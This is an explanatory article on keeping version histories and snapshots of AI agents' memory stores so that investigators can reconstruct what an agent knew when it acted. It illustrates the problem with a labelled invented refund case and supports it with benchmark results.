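# Versioning and snapshotting the persistent memory of AI agents for later investigation

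## What agent memory is and what an investigator needs from it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools to open files, query databases, send messages or issue payments. Many agents also have a memory store, meaning any storage outside the model that the agent reads and writes across sessions. Versioning that store means saving the content of each memory after every change, along with the time and author of the change. A snapshot is a copy of the whole store, or a fixed reference to it, at one moment. Developers also use versions and snapshots to undo bad edits, but they matter most after an incident, when an investigator needs to know what information the agent had when it acted and the store may have changed since.

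### What survives the end of a session

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next on its own. It works from its context window, which holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model generates text, the program around it runs any tool call in that text and appends the result to the window, and the model continues. The window's contents are lost when the session ends. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session of the coding agent Claude Code starts with a fresh context window.

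What persists is whatever the agent, or somebody else, wrote down outside the window. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey from June, call an agent "always-on" when its behavior at a given moment depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt. Running around the clock has nothing to do with it. An agent that wakes once a day and consults its notes qualifies, and one that runs nonstop but resets between requests does not. Their list of what persists goes well past remembered facts, to open tasks, permissions, access credentials and the conditions that trigger an action. An investigator should keep the longer list in mind, because a permission can change between the action and the inquiry just as a remembered fact can. (Some research systems also write what they learn into the model's own weights. Such memory has no separate record that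 anyone could look up, and it falls outside the term "memory store" as used here.)

Stored information affects the agent only once it is back in the context window, which can happen in several ways. The runtime inserts some files in full before the model starts, while others enter only if the agent opens them. For the notes it writes for itself, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of an index file, MEMORY.md, whichever comes first, at the start of a session and reads the remaining note files on demand. With Mem0, a memory service for developers, the application searches the store before a model call and decides which results to put into the prompt.

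Memory usually reaches the agent as text, whatever the route. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look up information about buildings, compared vector memory, graph memory and a single notes file on the same task. The agent searched the vector and graph versions through identical tools that returned text. An investigator has to examine the underlying store, because each kind changes in its own way.

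### Four kinds of store

Surveys classify memory stores differently. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), for instance, sorts them into linear, vector and structured. For reconstructing the past, it helps to distinguish four kinds. The example for all four is that a customer named Aster is on the Enterprise plan.

The simplest store is a directory of text files. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model requests file operations under a directory named /memories, and the developer's application carries them out on storage it controls and returns the contents as a tool result. The documentation's example is customer service, with one file of guidelines and another of refund policies. Aster's plan could be a line in a file called customers.txt. To change the line, the model sends a str_replace command with the old text and the new text, and the file then holds only the new text. Unless the application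 saves a copy first, this is an overwrite, a change that replaces a stored memory in place and keeps no copy of the old value.

A database of extracted facts holds short statements that a language model has drawn from conversations. When a user types "I prefer aisle seats", Mem0 stores "User prefers aisle seats" and, by default, does not store the transcript. A record in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* consists of a similar sentence and a scope, which in the sample record names the agent and the user. For Aster, the sentence might be "Aster is on the Enterprise plan", extracted from a support chat in which nobody used those exact words. An investigator who reads the database after an incident is therefore reading a model's paraphrase and needs the original conversation to check it.

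A vector database finds memories by meaning. It stores an embedding of each memory, a list of numbers that represents the text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Aster's sentence might become (0.12, −0.48, 0.31, …), though these values are made up and real embeddings often have hundreds more. The question "How much may we refund this customer, Aster?" shares hardly a word with the stored sentence, but their embeddings should be close. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes the usual search as top-K selection. The system scores each stored entry e by its similarity sim(e, k), where k is the question or keywords drawn from it. It then adds the K highest-scoring entries to the question and gives the result to the model.

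Nobody can read Aster's plan off those numbers, and *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists limited interpretability among the drawbacks of vector memory. The bigger problem for an investigator is that a memory's closeness in meaning to a query doesn't show whether the memory is current. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way to manage outdated memories, notes that a stale memory can stay highly relevant and still be retrieved. "Aster is on the Enterprise plan" matches a question about Aster's plan just as well the day after the plan ended as the day before.

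A knowledge graph stores facts as relations between things. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) describes the common form, in which a language model extracts triples of subject, predicate and object, and the system can record when it created or invalidated each one. Aster's triple would be (Aster, has plan, Enterprise). When the plan changes, the system can mark that triple as invalid and add (Aster, has plan, Standard) beside it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) names Zep, with its graph engine Graphiti, as a system of this type. In the Graphiti pattern that *IFCMemoryBench* tested, the store also keeps each past session as a time-stamped episode, which is the source record for the facts extracted from it. Graphs are thus the easiest of the four for an investigator to work backwards from, though extraction requires model calls and can drop detail from the original.

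Real products mix these. Mem0 keeps facts and metadata in an SQL database and embeddings in a vector database. If the developer turns on the option, it also keeps entities and relationships in a third store. A memory about Aster may then exist in all three places, and an investigator who restores one to 10 June has to restore the others to the same moment.

Memory stores tend to fill up with repeats and contradictions, so many systems use a process called consolidation, in which a language model usually merges, rewrites or deletes memories to keep the store short and consistent. Google Cloud's *Generate memories* describes this step as deciding whether newly extracted information should change or delete existing memories in the same scope. It can run in the background, with no user present. Mem0's automatic path now only adds memories. If a user moves from Austin to Seattle, Mem0 can add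 the new fact without rewriting the old one, and an application that wants a correction has to request it. The same conversation can therefore leave quite different memories in different products.

### Three questions inside "what did the agent believe?"

After an incident, the natural question is what the agent believed. "Belief" here means information held in memory and implies nothing about inner states. The question combines three others: what the memory store held at the time, which of its contents the system retrieved into the model's input, and which information the agent relied on, meaning that the action would have been different without it.

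Agents often fail to retrieve stored information. Line 201 of a MEMORY.md file, for example, is stored but isn't in the context window when a session starts. Zhang and colleagues measured this gap in search-based systems, using coding tasks that shared a project history. The best system they tried put 79% of the shared memory into the first recall of every related task, and Mem0 put in 58%. Some tasks never received the relevant history, even after further requests.

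Retrieval of a memory is even weaker evidence that the agent relied on it. In a controlled experiment, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026, *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*) gave models numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. For each of 74 questions, they built two inputs of four statements. One held the newest fact and three unrelated statements, and the other replaced one unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the fact. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question correctly from the first input and 44.6% from the second. Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where an answer changed from right to wrong, the model gave the obsolete value, although the correct one was also in the input.

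These are two small open models from one family, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for a current commercial agent. The facts were synthetic, and the obsolete value was often the one that is true in the real world (Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, against the "newer" Thomas Kyd), so some of the pull toward it may have come from the models' training rather than the old memory. Even so, the result shows that an investigator can't conclude that an agent used the right fact just because it was in the agent's input.

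Other work also suggests that agents may not act on information they have recalled. In the 400 scenarios of the benchmark *STALE* (2026), models that recognized a memory was outdated did not always apply the updated information, and models were easily misled by questions that assumed the outdated fact was still true. Ding and colleagues report that agents violated user corrections most of the time, even after recalling them. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the model reads its instruction files and tries to follow them, but that strict compliance is not guaranteed.

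An agent can also rely on information from outside its memory store. If a customer writes "as an Enterprise customer, I'd like a refund", the agent may take the customer's plan from that message and never consult its memory. Even a complete history of the store would then not show why the agent treated the customer as being on the Enterprise plan.

Each of the three questions needs its own evidence. A history of the memory store shows what it held. An investigator also needs a record of the model's input to establish what the system retrieved, but Zhang and colleagues find that current memory systems assemble this input afresh each time and keep no copy. A log entry with a file path is a poor substitute because the content at that path can change after the agent reads it. Some agent frameworks save a run's messages and tool outputs at each step, which provides the missing record for that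 run. Someone still has to test whether the agent relied on what was retrieved, because no record can settle that by itself.

Ding and colleagues combine these needs into a requirement they call temporal accountability, which means a system should be able to record what information it had, when it had it and why it acted. They found little work on meeting this requirement. Of the 435 publications they coded, 269 deal with retrieving state, 88 with auditing it and 27 with rolling it back. They offer these counts as rough scoping estimates, but the true imbalance could well be larger because they searched specifically for work on auditing and recovery. They also note that if the system never saved provenance, meaning where a memory came from and which later memories derive from it, an auditor can inspect only the current state.

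The survey limits its claim to state that is both lasting and consequential, in response to the objection that most agent memory is disposable and nobody needs to reconstruct it. An agent that remembers a favorite color can probably do without a history of its memory, but one that pays out money based on what it remembers probably needs one.

### The refund case

The following case is invented, including its names and amounts. A software company lets a support agent issue refunds without human sign-off, up to $5,000 for customers on the Enterprise plan and $500 for those on the Standard plan.

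| Moment | Event | Aster's real plan | Plan in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | The agent stores "Aster is on the Enterprise plan" | Enterprise | Enterprise |
| 1 June | Aster moves to the Standard plan | Standard | Enterprise |
| 10 June, 14:32 | The agent refunds Aster $4,800 without sign-off | Standard | Enterprise |
| 12 June, 10:05 | The agent overwrites the memory with "Standard plan" | Standard | Standard |
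| 15 June, 02:00 | Consolidation merges that memory with another | Standard | Standard, in a merged memory |
| 20 July | The investigation opens | Standard | Standard, in a merged memory |

The two right-hand columns show valid time (when a fact held in the world) and record time (when the store held it). They differ from 1 to 12 June, and the refund falls within that period.

On 20 July the investigator opens the store and finds Aster on the Standard plan. The payment log shows $4,800, the limit for Standard is $500, and the billing system confirms that Aster had been on Standard since 1 June. The investigator wrongly concludes that the agent knew the plan and broke the rule by $4,300. The mistake is easy to make because every item of evidence is true, and checking the memory against the billing system makes the conclusion look firmer. The investigator has assumed, without stating it, that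 the store held the same content on 10 June as on 20 July.

At 14:32 on 10 June, the store held "Enterprise". In this invented case, we can assume that the system retrieved this memory and that the agent relied on it, but a real investigator would have to establish both. The $4,800 refund was under the Enterprise limit, so the agent followed the rule, but it used information that had been out of date for nine days.

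The two findings require different fixes. If the agent saw the correct plan and ignored the limit, the company should have the payment tool block any refund above it. Anthropic similarly advises Claude Code users to use a hook, a command that runs outside the model's control, when they need to block an action regardless of what the model decides. If the plan was out of date, the agent could read it from the billing system each time it issues a refund, or the billing system could update the agent's memory whenever a plan changes.

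A company that picks the wrong finding may make a repair that would not have prevented the incident. Suppose it adds a check to the payment tool, and the check looks up the customer's plan in the agent's memory. On 10 June that check would have found "Enterprise" and let the $4,800 through.

The same misreading can also lead an investigator to clear an agent that did break the rule. If the store had held "Standard" on 10 June and a later edit had changed it to "Enterprise", the investigator in July would have concluded that the refund was within the limit and closed the case.

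## What is lost when memories are overwritten, merged or deleted

The memory store changed twice between 10 June, when the refund agent used it, and 20 July, when the investigator opened it. The overwrite on 12 June removed the word "Enterprise". The consolidation on 15 June merged the corrected memory into another one, so Aster's plan no longer had a separate record or date. Memory systems also lose history in several other ways. Depending on the operation, an investigator may lose the old value, the time of the change, the source of the memory, or all of these.

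### How history disappears

An overwrite destroys the old value and usually the record of when the store first held it. A file timestamp or a database column often preserves the time of the latest change. On 13 June, that timestamp would have shown that Aster's memory changed at 10:05 the day before, after the refund, which is a useful warning even with the old value gone. But if consolidation rewrites most of the store every night, almost every memory has a recent timestamp, and the investigator can't tell which ones changed in substance.

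In many systems, a language model decides what to overwrite or delete. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design of the Mem0 service. After each exchange of messages, a model extracts candidate facts, using a summary of the conversation and ten earlier messages as context. The system finds the ten stored memories closest to each candidate, and the model picks one of four operations. ADD creates a memory, UPDATE adds information to an existing one, DELETE removes a memory that the candidate contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing. If someone at Aster mentions the move to Standard, the model may delete the Enterprise memory. The investigator then loses both the old value and the grounds for the decision, which depended on which ten memories the search returned. A graph version in the same paper marks a contradicted relation as invalid instead of deleting it.

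Mem0 replaced this design with its current add-only one in April. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwrites sometimes erased key information, and deletes sometimes removed information that would matter later. Existing memories stay as they are after the switch, according to Mem0's migration guide, so whatever the old algorithm removed is still missing. Developers can still delete memories, give them an expiry date, or ask for the old behavior. Google's and Anthropic's hosted services, among others, still offer consolidation.

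Some systems rewrite a memory's description but not its text. *A-MEM* (2025) stores each note with keywords, tags and a line of context, all written by a model. When a new note arrives, the system shows the model that note and its nearest neighbors, and the model may rewrite the neighbors' context and tags. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that in the released code, the model decides whether to do this and supplies the new wording in a single call. A note's description can therefore change when nobody has said anything about its subject. Suppose that on 11 June the agent stores a note about a different customer leaving the Enterprise plan, and the model changes the context of Aster's note to "customers whose plan may have changed". In July the text of Aster's note is unchanged, but the investigator reads it beside a caution that the agent never had.

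Repeated summarization damages memories gradually, because each new summary is based on the last one. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) classes summarization, along with UPDATE and DELETE, as irreversible because the system can't recover a dropped detail. The paper predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of rounds, because a mistake in one summary affects what the system retrieves for the next. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that when memory was continuously updated, success on problems the agent had previously solved fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. In a static condition, success stayed at its ceiling even after 50 rounds. The underlying experience was the same throughout, so the paper attributes the decline to the consolidation step.

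A summary can also keep a fact but lose the hint that it was temporary. For example, "We're using the Enterprise plan" suggests an arrangement that may end, but that suggestion is lost if the memory is saved as "Aster uses the Enterprise plan". *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) tested matched sentences of this kind and found this change in all 11 models tested, and in Mem0, Graphiti and Letta. When only the verb form differed, models reading the notes judged the "-ing" version less likely to still be true. The tests covered few versions of each product and can't show how often this happens in deployment.

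Expiry removes a memory at a set age, and unless something logs the removal, no sign remains that the memory ever existed. Mem0's version of decay lowers the ranking of idle memories without deleting them, so their values survive, but the ranking that the agent's search produced at the time is lost. Mem0 also raises the ranking of recently accessed memories, so searching the live store through its normal interface may change the ranking that investigators want to reconstruct. They should copy the store first.

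People also edit memory without going through the agent. A developer corrects a line in a text editor, an administrator runs a database update, or a user deletes an entry on a settings page. The agent's log of tool calls doesn't record these changes, so the investigator loses both the old value and the identity of whoever changed it. In the refund case, a manager who heard about the payment could have corrected Aster's plan by hand on 12 June, and the July store would look the same. Who made the correction matters because, if the agent did, it had come across the right plan by then. Ding and colleagues discuss an interface that lets users see, edit and delete an agent's memories. They point out that nothing checks whether an edit leaves the store consistent, and that deleting a memory doesn't affect summaries or embeddings derived from it.

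### Losing the source

A memory can preserve a claim but lose its source. "Aster is on the Enterprise plan" may come from the billing system or from a customer seeking a refund. The wording is the same in both cases, but only the billing system is a good basis for paying out $4,800. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, which holds the claim and the later task fixed, varies only the authority of the source, and tests whether consolidation preserves that difference.

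Ding and colleagues call provenance "usually the first casualty of consolidation", because a summary replaces many sourced episodes with one unsourced text. They cite *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) on the loss of source attribution in plain-text memory. That paper gives the example of a woman named Joanna, whose conversations mention a first screenplay, a later project and a recent work. When asked how many screenplays she has written, a system that stores these mentions as loose sentences may count three, even though they are stages of one screenplay. The paper proposes MEMIR, which stores verbatim excerpts, search cues and factual claims as separate types of record. Every claim must point to at least one excerpt that supports it, and only claims can serve as facts in an answer.

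On a benchmark of 400 questions about 20 very long dialogues, MEMIR averaged 48.3 out of 100, against 40.7 for the next best system and 37.1 for Mem0. On questions that required resolving a contradiction, it scored 32.3 and the runner-up scored 20.6. But NEMORI beat it by 74.8 to 70.2 on another benchmark's multi-hop questions, which need several facts at once. These results support the survey's claim only indirectly. MEMIR also searches by several routes and reranks what it finds, so comparing whole systems can't show how much of the gain comes from keeping sources. The scores also measure whether answers are right, and an answer can be right even when its source is gone.

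*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) offers more direct evidence because it inspected what two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. Of the proposals that applied only in limited circumstances, OpenJarvis kept the restrictions on just 4–11%. If a support agent like this suggests the Enterprise plan to Aster and gets no reply, its memory may later list Aster as having that plan. An investigator could not tell from that entry that it began as a sales suggestion.

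Programming errors can also erase a memory's provenance. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that its own consolidation code rebuilt each merged record's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any provenance not on the list, including a tag that another team relied on. A regression test now checks that this information survives. Provenance must also be recorded in the first place, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends saving the source, time, author, supporting evidence and type of transformation with every write.

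### Three histories that end in one sentence

Even a capable investigator or model may not be able to work backwards from the final store. Suppose the other memory in the merge of 15 June was that Aster wants invoices by email. The store now reads "Aster is on the Standard plan and wants invoices by email." At least three histories could have produced that sentence. The first is what happened in the refund case.

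| Writes before the merge on 15 June | Plan in memory at 14:32 on 10 June | Finding about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May: "Enterprise". 12 June: the agent overwrites it with "Standard" | Enterprise | The agent kept to the limit but used outdated information |
| 20 May: "Enterprise". 1 June: a billing update overwrites it with "Standard" | Standard | The agent had the correct plan and exceeded the limit by $4,300 |
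| 20 May: "Enterprise". 3 June: the memory expires. 12 June: the agent stores "Standard" | None | The agent paid without a stored plan, perhaps on the customer's word |

The first two findings again assume that the system retrieved the memory and the agent relied on it. They call for the two different repairs described earlier. The third finding calls for a rule that the agent must look up the plan before it pays.

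If f(h) is the final store that a history h produces, then here f(h₁) = f(h₂) = f(h₃), so f has no inverse. An inverse would have to return three different histories for the same sentence, but a function returns only one result for each input. Better reasoning doesn't change this, and neither does asking the agent, which in a new session has the same merged sentence to work from. Investigators can often still identify the true history, but they need evidence from outside the final store, such as a backup or a saved conversation.

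*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) states the limit in terms of information theory. Let X be the original history, Z = g(X) what the system keeps of it, and A the answer to some later question. The data processing inequality then gives

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

where I, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Say the investigator considers the three histories equally likely and wants to know which plan was in memory at 14:32. With three equally likely answers, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The full history removes all of it, so I(A; X) = 1.58. The final store is identical in all three cases and removes none, so I(A; Z) = 0. Real stores are usually less tidy, and a leftover timestamp or an odd phrase may put the figure somewhere in between. But no amount of processing can raise it above what the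 kept material contains.

Running the consolidation again from the original conversations may not reproduce the lost memories either. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* found that the same experiences could produce qualitatively different memories, depending on the order and grouping of the updates. Someone who has every conversation but no record of how the system ordered and grouped them could end up with a different memory store from the one the agent had.

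### How much a final store retains

*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that measures how much an agent's memory retains about a user after ordinary use. It has 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden attributes covering skills, knowledge, past events, self-image and preferences about how an assistant should help, which might include a liking for blunt feedback. Each attribute has an everyday task, generated to give the user a chance to reveal it. A separate model rejected tasks whose wording gave the attribute away. The agent worked through all 31 tasks with one user, reading and writing memory as it went, then started afresh with the next.

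Information can get lost at three steps:

hidden attributes → (expose) → evidence → (collect) → final store → (recover) → estimate

In the expose step, the user reveals some of the attributes in conversation. In the collect step, the memory system decides what to write, merge or revise. In the recover step, a model tries to fill in each attribute from the final store, and another model grades the result from 0 to 1. The researchers ran this last step once with the whole store and once with only the five memories that the system's search returned. A large gap between the two scores means the store holds evidence that the search missed.

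| Memory setting | Score from the whole store | Score from five search results |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | – |
| Every turn kept verbatim | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| A-MEM (evolving notes) | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 (extracted and consolidated facts) | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Mem-T (a model trained to manage memory) | 0.130 | 0.465 |

Mem-T's 0.130 isn't comparable with the other figures because its whole store, an average of 471 memories of about 1,000 characters each, no longer fit into the reading model's context window. All five settings, including the one without memory, completed about 99.9% of the tasks, so one can learn very little about the state of an agent's memory from how well it performs its tasks.

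The benchmark also classifies why attributes were not recovered. Given Mem0's whole store, the reading model recovered 961 of the 1,550 attributes. The grading models classified 494 of the misses as memory failures, meaning that the conversation had contained enough evidence. In 44 cases the task hadn't invited the information, in 46 the assistant never approached the topic, and in 5 the simulated user held back. When the reading model received only five search results instead of the whole store, memory failures rose to 687. Human auditors checked 30 cases classified as memory failures and found the evidence in the conversation in only 22, so the category is probably somewhat too large.

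The verbatim store keeps every turn, yet 481 of its misses were also attributed to memory when the model read the whole store. Nothing had disappeared from that store, so these misses must come from errors in reading, grading or classifying the causes. Mem0's extraction and merging lowered the whole-store score by only 0.011 compared with the verbatim store. Consolidation seems to preserve most of what is needed to describe a user, but it does less well on past events, which investigators usually ask about. With the whole store available, the three comparable systems scored between 0.42 and 0.45 on past events and about 0.77 on preferences, because recovering an event also requires the link between what happened and what followed.

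None of these scores covers past states of the store. The hidden attributes stay fixed for the whole run, and the benchmark tests only the store's final contents. A system could overwrite memories without keeping any record of the old ones and still score a perfect 1. For example, the store of 20 July would get full marks for Aster's plan but would still mislead the investigator about 10 June.

### The case for overwriting

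Developers have a good reason to overwrite memories, because old facts that remain retrievable can make an agent perform worse. The first section described models that gave an obsolete answer even though the current one was also in their input. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outdated memory can be worse than no memory, using 160 simulated tasks in four phases, repeated with 50 random seeds. In each task the agent chooses a tool, and a hidden condition determines which tool works. The condition reverses in the third phase, so the tool that memory recommends is then wrong. An agent with append-only memory, in which every stored experience stays retrievable, succeeded in 0.21 of the tasks in that phase, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory. The gap was much wider in a similar test with changing user preferences, where the agent with append-only memory scored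 0.14 and the agent with no memory scored 0.84.

Overwriting did no better than append-only memory in the tool test, also scoring 0.21. The overwriting agent saved only successful experiences, so the outdated one stayed in place until a different tool happened to work. The evidence for overwriting comes from a separate benchmark, where it scored 0.89 and append-only memory scored 0.58. In that benchmark, the text states each new fact outright and a language model answers questions about it. The tool and preference tests used fixed programs instead of a language model, so their scores show how a memory rule performs if the agent follows its memory. A current model might notice the failures and stop trusting its memory.

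The harm comes from retrieving the old value, however, and a system can prevent that without destroying it. TEPA, the mechanism that Zhou and colleagues propose, gives each memory a key for its subject and a value for its claim, such as "Aster's plan" and "Enterprise". It counts the later observations that support the value (s) and those that conflict with it (f), and estimates the memory's validity as

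q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

A memory loses its active status if its q is below 0.3 after at least five observations. For example, one supporting and four conflicting observations give a q of 2/7, or about 0.29. A second rule can deactivate a memory sooner, for instance when only one of the last three outcomes was a success. In either case, the system moves the memory to an archive that ordinary retrieval doesn't search. TEPA scored 0.95 in the reversed phase of the tool test and matched overwriting's 0.89 on the stated facts, while keeping the old values. After a million updates, a TEPA lookup took 0.3 microseconds, compared with 0.4 for overwriting and about 4,000 for an append-only store that has to scan everything.

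Mem0's add-only design instead relies on ranking to put the current fact ahead of the old one. The company reports that its score on questions about updated knowledge rose from 79.5 to 93.6, though the same release also changed how retrieval works. Resolving contradictions was its weakest category on a benchmark with a million tokens of history, at 35.7, so ranking apparently doesn't remove the problem that overwriting was meant to solve.

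An archive like TEPA's depends on recognizing that two memories concern the same subject. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys, success in the reversed phase fell from 0.95 to 0.78. On a much longer version of the stated-facts test, TEPA scored zero and append-only memory scored 0.35, so keeping old entries out of reach isn't always better. TEPA's definition of a memory includes when it was created but not when it was revoked, and a revoked memory can become active again if the facts change back. In the refund case, the archive would show an investigator that the store had once held "Enterprise", but not whether that memory was still active at 14:32 on 10 June.

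## Recording changes so that any past state can be queried

To show what was active at 14:32, a store has to keep the time of every change and the value it replaced. Developers can do this with a log of changes, periodic copies of the whole store, or both.

### Change logs and snapshots

A change log is an append-only list of every write to memory. To recover a past state, a program starts with the memory's contents when logging began and applies the entries in order up to the chosen moment. *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?*, a guide from Akka, which sells this kind of log, describes the recovered state as exact. An ordinary application log records the agent's output, so an investigator has to infer the state behind it.

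The replay is exact only if every change went through the log, and an administrator who edits the database by hand may bypass the log. The log must also hold the result of each change. If an entry contains only the instruction to consolidate Aster's memories, the replay has to call a language model again, and the model may merge them differently.

A snapshot is quick to restore and doesn't depend on an unbroken chain of entries, but it covers only one moment. Suppose the company copies the refund agent's memory every midnight. The copies from the start of 10 June and the start of 11 June both contain "Enterprise", so the store probably held "Enterprise" at 14:32. But someone could have corrected the memory at noon, and a write at 16:00 could have reversed the correction. A memory that the agent wrote and deleted the same afternoon would appear in neither copy.

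Most systems that need both speed and completeness keep every change in a log and also take occasional snapshots. To rebuild a past state, a program loads the last snapshot before the chosen moment and replays only the changes logged between the two.

The spacing of the snapshots determines the cost. Let S be the size of the store, w the number of writes a day, e the size of one log entry and k the number of writes between snapshots. Then

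daily storage = (w/k)S + we

and a rebuild replays at most k − 1 changes, because the k-th has a snapshot of its own. For a store of 200 MB with 500 writes a day and 100 kB per entry, this gives:

| Snapshot after every … writes | Storage per day | Most changes to replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 100 GB | 0 |
| 100 | 1.05 GB | 99 |
| 500 (once a day) | 250 MB | 499 |
| 2,000 (every four days) | 100 MB | 1,999 |
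| Log only | 50 MB | every change since logging began |

Increasing k from 1 to 100 saves 99% of the storage, and a database can apply 99 saved changes almost instantly. Wider spacing soon saves little more. At k = S/e, here 2,000, the snapshots take up as much space as the log, so dropping them entirely would only halve the total. Without snapshots, if logging began on 20 May, rebuilding the state at 14:32 on 10 June would mean replaying about 10,800 changes, and one damaged entry could corrupt every state after it.

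The formula assumes that each snapshot is a full copy. A system that stores unchanged data once and refers to it from later snapshots uses much less storage, which can make frequent snapshots practical. The research system ChronoMem takes one on every write. The number of writes, w, also has to include those made during consolidation. A nightly job that rewrites 2,000 memories adds 2,000 to w, and taking a snapshot just before it runs is sensible.

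An entry of 100 kB is large for a single fact. In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) measured a store of facts that a model had extracted from chat histories. Each fact took about 2 kB as text and metadata, plus about 10 kB for its embedding. At 12 kB per entry, the log in the example would grow by only 6 MB a day. Embeddings would make up most of a snapshot, and vector databases have built-in functions for snapshotting them.

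### What a change record should contain

A log that holds only new values is enough to rebuild the store but not to explain its contents. The table shows a fuller record of the 15 June merge, with invented identifiers.

| Field | Entry for the merge |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 13,042 |
| Memory identifiers | mem-17 (version 2) and mem-42 (version 1), replaced by mem-58 (version 1) |
| Old content | "Aster is on the Standard plan"; "Aster wants invoices by email" |
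| New content | "Aster is on the Standard plan and wants invoices by email" |
| Time | 15 June, 02:00:07 |
| Author | Nightly consolidation job |
| Session | Job run 26; no user present |
| Source | The two old versions, each with a link to its own source |
| Model and prompt | Model version, prompt version, settings and the model's full reply |

The old content in each record should match the new content in the previous record for the same memory. Storing it twice lets an investigator detect edits that bypassed the log. If one record for mem-17 ends with "Enterprise" and the next begins with "Standard", somebody changed the memory in between. A program can also use the old values to work backwards from the present store when the early snapshots are missing.

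Some logs save a hash instead of the content. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text almost certainly produces a different code. Investigators can use the hash to confirm that a copy found elsewhere is genuine, but they can't recover the text from it. An investigator who suspects that the old memory read "Aster is on the Enterprise plan" could hash that sentence and compare, but the hashes will match only if the guess is exactly right. Hashes are therefore adequate only when another system keeps the full versions.

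The sequence number matters because old values are hard to interpret without their order. Qin and Lu tested this with 140 simulated household objects that were moved repeatedly. After eight moves, a small model that read search results ranked by similarity named the object's current location in 25% of cases. Its accuracy rose to 64.3% when each line had an arrival number, and to 94.3% when it received the object's own moves in order, though that version also left out the moves of other objects. A larger model scored only 33.6% on the similarity-ranked results. Both were open models far less capable than the current frontier, but an investigator who asks a model to read a memory history should still sort it first.

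The last row of the table matters when a language model chose between conflicting memories. *TOKI* (Ziming Wang, 2026) treats each such choice as a verdict that the system must save before it changes the store. The log stores the verdict under the facts the model compared, along with the prompt, random seed, model version, temperature and a hash of any tool output. After a crash or during a replay, the system looks up the saved verdict instead of asking the model again.

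Wang proves that this kind of logging is necessary for consistent replay, within a model of database behavior, whenever the language model can give different verdicts on the same input. The reason is simple. If the model prefers one of two facts with probability p, two independent calls disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is 18% for p = 0.9. Repeating the same seed and temperature doesn't guarantee the same answer, because differences in hardware or in a provider's service can also affect it. The saved verdict is thus the field that makes replay possible, and the settings help explain how the verdict came about. According to Wang, every deployed system in the audit omitted this log.

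### Valid time and record time

A change log records when each fact was written, which can differ from when it became true. Martin Fowler's essay *Temporal Patterns* gives the example of an employee, Dinsdale, whose company believed on 25 February that his pay rate was $100 and ran payroll at that rate. What the company later learned about his rate doesn't change the check he cashed. Fowler concludes that a pay rate has two histories that matter, the one the company knows now and the one it knew on 25 February.

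Database engineers call a store bitemporal if it keeps both valid time (when a fact held in the world) and record time (when the store held it). Each row then needs four times, a start and an end for each period. In the refund case, a bitemporal store would contain these rows on 20 July:

| Row | Aster's plan | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded from | Recorded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Enterprise | 20 May | – | 20 May | 12 June, 10:05 |
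| B | Enterprise | 20 May | 1 June | 12 June, 10:05 | – |
| C | Standard | 1 June | – | 12 June, 10:05 | – |

A dash means that the period has no known end. Row A is what the store held when the agent issued the refund, and its open "valid to" means that the store gave no sign the plan had ended. The correction on 12 June closes row A and adds two rows. Row B records that Aster had been on Enterprise until 1 June, and row C records the Standard plan from that date. (The merge on 15 June would replace row C with a row that also mentions invoices. The table leaves it out because it doesn't affect the plan.)

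An as-of query states a moment on each timeline. The following one asks for Aster's plan on 10 June, as the store had it at 14:32 that day:

```sql
SELECT plan
FROM   customer_memory
WHERE  customer = 'Aster'
  AND  valid_from <= '2026-06-10 14:32'
  AND  (valid_to IS NULL OR valid_to > '2026-06-10 14:32')
  AND  recorded_from <= '2026-06-10 14:32'
  AND  (recorded_to IS NULL OR recorded_to > '2026-06-10 14:32');
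```

Only row A passes all four conditions, so the answer is Enterprise. If the investigator changes the two record-time conditions to 20 July and leaves the valid-time conditions alone, row A drops out because its record period ended on 12 June, and row B drops out because Enterprise ended on 1 June. Row C remains, so the answer is Standard. Both answers are correct, and the investigator can tell from the difference that the agent's store was out of date on 10 June. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a retrieval function for agents that takes the same two choices as separate inputs, a "world time" and a "query time".

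Because the query uses "greater than" rather than "greater than or equal to", each period includes its start and excludes its end. For exactly 10:05 on 12 June, the query therefore returns only the corrected rows.

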